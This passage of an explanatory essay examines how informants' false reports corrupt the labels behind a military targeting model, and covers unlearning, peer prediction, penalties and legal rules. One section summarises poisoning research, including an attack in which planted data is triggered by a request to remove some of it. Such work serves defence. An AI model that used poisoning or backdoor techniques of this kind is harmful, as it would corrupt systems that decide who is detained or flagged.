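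De Santana and Cordeiro acknowledge that they measured only overall accuracy. The lies about the village barely changed the model's overall accuracy, so an unlearning method could score very well on their test and still leave everyone there flagged. Pawelczyk and colleagues' targeted tests are a better guide to an informant's lies, although they designed their poisoned data more carefully than the trader could have. An army that has the resources to retrain its model should do so. If it doesn't, it should check whether unlearning has changed the scores of the people the lies affected.

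Sometimes an army can't retrain a model because it bought the model and never had the training data. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption. Training the model further on these examples strengthens the corruption, and the model's settings are then moved in the opposite direction. This recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. If an informant lied out of a private grudge, however, somebody would have to know what the lies were like to make up similar ones. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing hidden triggers is still an unsolved problem and that organisations should combine several defences.

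Removing labels can also do harm. Suppose informants have falsely accused only two people in the village, giving it a score of 3/20, or 15%. An honest elder supplied ten of the "innocent" labels. If the trader's friends persuade the army that the elder is a liar, and engineers delete his labels, the score rises to 3/10, or 30%, and everyone is over the threshold. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes a deliberate version of this, in which an attacker plants data with almost no visible effect and then triggers the attack by asking for some of it to be removed. In some of the experiments in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), unlearning more than doubled an attack's success rate. Before removing a source's labels, engineers should therefore check whose scores would rise as well as whose would fall.

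### Decisions made before the correction

Correcting a model changes its scores but doesn't release people whom soldiers detained because of the old ones. Whoever withdraws a source also has to find the decisions that depended on it. This requires a log of the model version that scored each person, the score, and what officials did next.

In the village, the army should run the corrected model on all 20 people and review its past actions against each of them. Fourteen never appeared in anyone's report, so a search for the informants' names or for the people they accused would miss them. The army should also look for labels that its own actions created. If soldiers detained one of the 14 and recorded him as a "confirmed insurgent", his entry has no link to the discredited informants, and the next model will be trained on it. In the Iraqi case, the notice about the fabricator did not even get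 his own report withdrawn, which was a much simpler correction.

People who learn that a model has flagged them could help find false labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* suggests finding the smallest set of training labels that could have changed a decision, so that the person affected can check them and object to any that are wrong. That could work for a benefit claim, but an army won't show a suspect the labels behind his score, partly because they could reveal who informed on him. Someone else would have to check them for him. If he is already dead, that person can still correct his record and keep it out of the next model's training data.

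## Payments, penalties and legal rules

Weighting labels, auditing them and retraining a model all deal with lies that informants have already told. An agency can also try to ensure that informants don't gain by lying.

### Learning rules that make lying pointless

Suppose a town council asks three shopkeepers how many patrols a week their street needs. They want 2, 3 and 10. If they answer truthfully and the council takes the mean, it sends 5. The third shopkeeper could report 20, which would raise the mean to about 8.3, much closer to what he wants. If the council takes the median, it sends 3, and reporting 20 changes nothing because 3 is still the middle number. He can move the median only by reporting less than 3, which would take it further from 10.

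The mean minimises the total squared distance from the reports, and the median minimises the total absolute distance. In *Incentive compatible regression learning*, Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010) show that this difference carries over to models that predict a number for each case. In their basic setting, each person labels one case and wants the model's prediction for it to be as close as possible to the honest label. If the training program minimises total absolute error, no group can lie in a way that helps one member without hurting another. The proof assumes that the program breaks ties in a fixed way and that any blend of two allowed rules is also allowed. If the program minimises squared error, as many do, people can sometimes gain by exaggerating. In one example, two people want predictions of 2 and 0, and the program predicts 1 if both report honestly. If the first person reports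 4 instead, the program predicts 2, as that person wanted.

This protection costs some accuracy. In the patrol example, the squared errors add up to 38 for the mean and 50 for the median, about a third more. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, work out the worst case for linear models. Their rule minimises

$$\sum_i \sqrt{\tau_i}\,\lvert y_i - x_i^{\top}\beta\rvert,$$

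where $y_i$ is person $i$'s report, $x_i^{\top}\beta$ is the model's prediction, and $\tau_i$ measures how easily the model can bend towards that person. For a model with $d$ adjustable numbers, the squared error is never more than $d+1$ times the smallest possible, and no other deterministic rule that makes lying pointless can promise better. The factor is 2 for a single number, such as the patrols, and 21 for a model with 20 adjustable numbers. Most real data would probably lose much less. There is also some evidence that people respond to such rules. Huang and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people misreported more under ordinary least squares, which minimises squared error, than under a rule that made lying pointless.

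Yes-or-no labels are harder to protect. *Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) describes a university committee deciding whether to continue a strike. Each member reports how many people in their department support it. If 60% of a department opposes the strike, its representative can help that majority by claiming that everyone does. The committee could prevent this by counting each whole department for the side most of its members support, because exaggerating would then have no effect.

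That rule can produce a result that a large majority opposes, though. Suppose there are 100 departments of 100 people each. In 51 of them, 51 people oppose the strike and 49 support it, while everyone in the other 49 departments supports it. The committee would end the strike, although 7,399 people support it and only 2,601 oppose it. Meir and colleagues prove that, with two options, a deterministic rule that makes lying pointless can keep the number of people on the losing side to at most three times the minimum possible. No such rule can guarantee less than that, but one that uses chance can cut the factor to two.

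With more than two options, one method picks a labeller at random and fits the model to that person's labels alone. Lying is then pointless, because people who aren't picked have no influence and the person who is picked gets the model that suits them best by labelling honestly. If everyone labels the same cases, the expected number of errors is at most three times the minimum. Without a restriction like this on the cases, it is practically impossible to make lying pointless and stay close to the best accuracy. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (2024) adds that even correct outside advice doesn't let deterministic rules do both when there are just three possible ways to label the cases.

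In all these results, people are honest if they report what they want the model to predict. The fuel trader believes her competitor is innocent but wants the army to flag him anyway. A rule that made this kind of honesty her best choice would only get her to say "insurgent" without exaggerating. Picking one labeller at random would be worse, since it would sometimes let her decide the whole model.

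A median can still limit the damage when many people label the same group. In the village where informants falsely accused five people, six of the 20 residents had the label "insurgent". A program that minimised squared error would give the village a score of 30%, while one that minimised absolute error would give it zero, and the informants would need ten false accusations to raise that score. But the second program would also give zero to every other group in which fewer than half the people were insurgents, which is nearly every group in a district with a base rate of 0.5%.

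Payments can help when people care about many cases at once. Dekel and colleagues show that the agency can make the gain from lying as small as it likes if it collects enough data and adjusts each labeller's payment according to how well the model fits everyone else. But members of a coalition can influence one another's payments, so the trader and her brother might still profit. Without payments, Dekel and colleagues can guarantee a total error at most three times the minimum, but only for some simple kinds of model.

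### Paying sources to predict one another

An agency that can't check reports can still pay sources according to what other sources say. Paying for simple agreement doesn't work well, because a source with unusual information would do better to hide it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) solves this with a method called peer prediction, which pays each source according to how well their report predicts another source's.

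In their example, half of all products are good. A good product gives 85% of buyers a good experience, and a bad one gives 45%. A buyer who has a bad experience should lower her opinion of the product but still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If the agency paid her for agreeing with the next buyer, she would lie and say "good".

Under peer prediction, she reports only her experience. The agency calculates the probability $g$ of each possible report from the other buyer, given what she said, and pays her

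$$\alpha \ln g(\text{the other buyer's report} \mid \text{her report}),$$

plus a fixed sum to keep the total positive. If she truthfully says "bad", she expects a score of about −0.69 before the agency multiplies it by $\alpha$. If she says "good", the agency will assume a 71% chance that the other buyer will too. That is too confident, so her expected score falls to about −0.75. Honesty is therefore her best choice as long as the other buyer is honest.

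The gap is small, and it has to outweigh whatever she could gain by lying. Miller and colleagues point out that the agency can raise $\alpha$ to overcome any conflict of interest up to a size it chooses. If saying "good" would earn her $2,000 from someone else, $\alpha$ would have to be about $30,000 to cancel that out. A buyer who said "good" could then receive over $25,000 more or less depending on a stranger's report. The agency also has to guess how large the stake is, and it would pay these sums even to people with no stake.

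Collusion is another weakness. If every buyer always said "good", each would score −0.34, which is better than the average of −0.63 if everyone were honest. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison source at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns and sometimes asking an outside expert. These measures would not help an officer whose only other source was the trader's brother.

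People learn to collude in this way. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an online experiment in which people played a simple peer-prediction game many times. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while a group that received a flat fee was more honest. Collusion was unusually easy in this game and telling the truth took no effort, so peer prediction might work better where sources have to work to find something out.

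Telling people that honesty would earn them the most money worked better in several experiments in the same review. In one, people who didn't have to carry out their answer said they would donate 77% of their earnings. People who had to donate gave 44%, and a group told that honest answers would maximise their rewards said 47%. The review warns that this promise may be untrue and therefore deceptive. The temptations in these experiments were also small, so the results are weak evidence of how someone who could double her fuel sales would respond.

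If an agency can check some reports itself, it may not need peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares paying people based on random spot checks alone with paying them based on both spot checks and peer prediction. Under fairly natural conditions, using spot checks alone made honesty the best choice with less checking. This method also doesn't depend on whether the other sources are honest.

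Other methods of comparing sources need more overlap in what sources know than an army usually has. *Divide and Confer* (2025) explains that punishing sources who disagree works best when each person's information is largely dispensable because others know the same things. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, proves that honesty can remain nearly the best choice for sources who start with different beliefs, provided there are enough sources. The trader says she alone saw her competitor hand over money, so by her account the army has no other witness to compare her with.

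Even seeing the truth later doesn't fully solve the problem of outside stakes. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study a government that asks experts how likely a flood is, decides how much to spend on barriers and later pays the experts according to whether a flood happened. Some of the experts gain or lose from the spending. Let $f(Q)$ be what the government would spend if it knew the experts' real beliefs, and $F(R)$ what it spends after hearing their reports. For any payment scheme, there are beliefs for which

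$$\lvert F(R)-f(Q)\rvert \ge \frac{\gamma}{\beta} \times \text{sensitivity},$$

where $\gamma$ is the total size of the experts' stakes, $\beta$ is the budget for paying them, and the sensitivity measures how strongly the decision responds to their beliefs. Doubling the budget halves this minimum distortion, but no finite budget removes it unless the government ignores the experts altogether.

The result is more encouraging about bribery. If a construction company has to pay the experts to exaggerate, an agency with a large enough budget can make the bribes cost more than they are worth to the company. This might deter people from hiring go-betweens to pass on false tips, as some reportedly did in Afghanistan. But the payments depend on learning the truth later, which often doesn't happen after an air strike. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) observes that the more common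 versions of peer prediction assume sources care only about what the agency pays them, with no outside stake in the outcome.

### Penalties for false reports

A penalty for lying can also frighten honest informants, since an officer could wrongly decide that a true report was a lie.

In the earlier payoff example, the trader lied because her expected gain of $600 exceeded her expected penalty of $200. If honest informants face the same expected penalty, a neighbour who has really seen a courier but would get only a $50 reward stays silent. The penalty deters the honest neighbour but not the trader, who has more to gain. To avoid this, the army must be much more likely to fine liars than honest people, which requires checking that it often can't do.

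California used to make it a crime to knowingly file a false complaint against a police officer, and complainants had to sign a warning about this. According to Daily Journal's *State Supreme Court strikes down law punishing false police misconduct complaints* (2025), the state's highest court ruled 6–1 that the law violated the right to free speech because it deterred people from filing truthful or well-intentioned complaints. GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch* quotes the court, which accepted that false claims do real harm but found the law too broad. The California Department of Justice's *Changes in the Law Regarding California Penal Code Section 148.6 and Complaints* (2026) confirms that the criminal penalty and the warning no longer apply.

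Chicago Justice Project's *Affidavit Overrule in CPD Disciplinary Investigations* explains that, from 2004, civilians who complained about a Chicago police officer had to swear that the complaint was true, under threat of prosecution for perjury. The threat may rarely have been carried out. Catolico reported that a spokesperson for the agency that investigated complaints couldn't name a case in which anyone had used a sworn statement against a complainant in court.

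Investigators could ask for permission to continue without a sworn statement if they found other evidence. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Evaluation of the Use of the Affidavit Override in Disciplinary Investigations* (2023) found that investigators upheld allegations more often in cases continued this way than in cases with a sworn statement. This shows that a refusal to swear was a poor reason to assume a complaint was false, though not that unsworn complaints were more truthful, because investigators needed supporting evidence before they could continue. Agencies had often closed cases for lack of a sworn statement even when somebody was suing the city over the same events.

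Ba (2020) found in *Going the Extra Mile* that the time and effort of complaining deterred people in Chicago from reporting police misconduct, especially people who had been seeking help from the police. He estimated that a greater burden would lower the share of complaints upheld when officers were accused of failing to provide a service, but raise it when they were accused of violating constitutional rights. Making it harder to complain therefore doesn't reliably filter out the weakest cases. Illinois banned the sworn-statement requirement in 2021, according to CheckCU.

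Rewards attract both true and false reports. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* notes that false reports haven't been a major problem for several American programmes that pay people to report corporate fraud. Its model implies that an agency must set rewards, penalties for lying and the standard of proof together. For example, if informants face severe retaliation, they need larger rewards, and the agency then needs tougher penalties for people who lie to get them.

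*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. Whistleblower offices already sort through tens of thousands of unhelpful tips a year. But if false tips often led to fines, companies would expect to be fined whether or not they obeyed the law, and would have less reason to obey it. Kalyvas makes a similar argument about armed groups that kill at random.

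Protecting informants from retaliation may not be enough to improve decisions either. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020), protection led to more reports of misbehaviour but didn't improve detection or deterrence as the paper's theory had predicted. False claims and less informative reports were only part of the reason.

### Jailhouse informants and anonymous callers

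American courts have long dealt with one kind of interested informant, the prisoner who says that a cellmate confessed. The National Registry of Exonerations reported in 2015 that such informants had testified in about 8% of the wrongful convictions it had recorded. That figure doesn't measure how often jailhouse informants lie, because nobody knows how many have testified truthfully.

Several states now have special rules for these witnesses. Texas doesn't allow a conviction based on a jailhouse informant's testimony unless other evidence connects the defendant with the crime. California has a similar rule, and it also bars a second jailhouse informant from corroborating the first unless the side that calls him shows that the two haven't discussed their testimony. This addresses the problem of the trader and her brother, although two prisoners who have never spoken could still both lie to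 get shorter sentences.

Texas also requires prosecutors to track the jailhouse informants they use and the benefits they offer, and Connecticut created a statewide tracking system in 2019. With such records, a defence lawyer could learn that a witness had claimed to hear confessions from three other cellmates. At Guantánamo, a similar record attached to every statement would have shown analysts how many men Basardah had accused. It is hard to tell how many wrongful convictions these rules have prevented, because an exoneration often comes decades after the trial.

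Requiring several accusers can backfire when each describes a different act. In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2020) model a man who has two chances to commit an offence, each in front of a different witness. A judge will punish him severely if it seems likely enough that he committed at least one offence. In the model, the judge ends up convicting him only if both witnesses accuse him, so he commits at most one offence. A witness who saw an offence therefore expects that the other saw nothing, and she may stay silent because a lone accuser is more likely to face retaliation. A witness who saw nothing has more reason to think the other saw an offence, which makes a false accusation more tempting. Reports therefore become less informative.

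Pei and Strulovici find that this problem disappears if the judge considers each alleged offence separately. An army that adds up reports about different acts to decide whether someone is an insurgent may have the same problem. It would avoid this by requiring two independent witnesses to the same delivery of money, but few secret deliveries have that many.

Staff at child-abuse hotlines may not know who is calling. In 2023 Texas stopped its child-welfare agency from accepting anonymous reports, though callers can still go to the police. New York's legislature passed a bill against anonymous reports in 2025. If staff have a caller's name, they can keep it from the family and still notice that the same person has called repeatedly or is a parent fighting for custody.

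Fewer calls after such a law could mean fewer lies or fewer true warnings, so to judge whether the law worked, a state would have to find out whether it was missing more children in danger. The law might not have fixed the repeat-call labels in Allegheny County, because a parent in a custody dispute may be willing to give his name.

### What the users of the data must do

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan an attack, including one based on an informant's report, to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. When in doubt about whether someone is a civilian, they must treat him as one. Britain stated when it joined that this presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information. The United States and Israel haven't joined the treaty, but since 2023 the Pentagon's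 law of war manual has required commanders to presume that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise.

These rules don't mention an informant's motive, but they can make it relevant. In the border town, a person named by the bus driver had only about a 20% chance of being an insurgent, and a commander who knew that could hardly claim to have no doubt. But a false report is also "available information". An officer who saw the trader's report, graded "probably true", next to an accurate log of her competitor's border crossings might sincerely feel no doubt. What is feasible also depends on the circumstances, and an officer with a long list of targets may say he had no time to find out who sold fuel.

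The European Union's AI Act has more detailed rules about the data used to train "high-risk" systems, which include some that decide who gets public benefits or help police assess whether someone will commit a crime. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Developers must record where it came from, look for biases and guard against attempts to manipulate it, including data poisoning. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

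A welfare office that followed these rules carefully would have good reason to ask whether neighbours' tips had distorted its records. It is less clear whether a spiteful neighbour counts as someone trying to manipulate the training data, since he may not know that such data exists. The Act doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't apply to the army's targeting system.

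The data-security guidance that American agencies published with Australia, Britain and New Zealand in May 2025 is advice rather than law. It encourages organisations to record where their data came from, but doesn't tell them to find out what a source stood to gain.

Of these rules, only those on jailhouse informants require officials to record an informant's stake, and they mainly cover what the state offers in return. A prosecutor's records might show that a prisoner got a year off his sentence, but not that he owed the defendant money. The fuel trader's reward would come from her new customers, so it would not appear in an army's records even if the army recorded every payment and favour it gave its informants.
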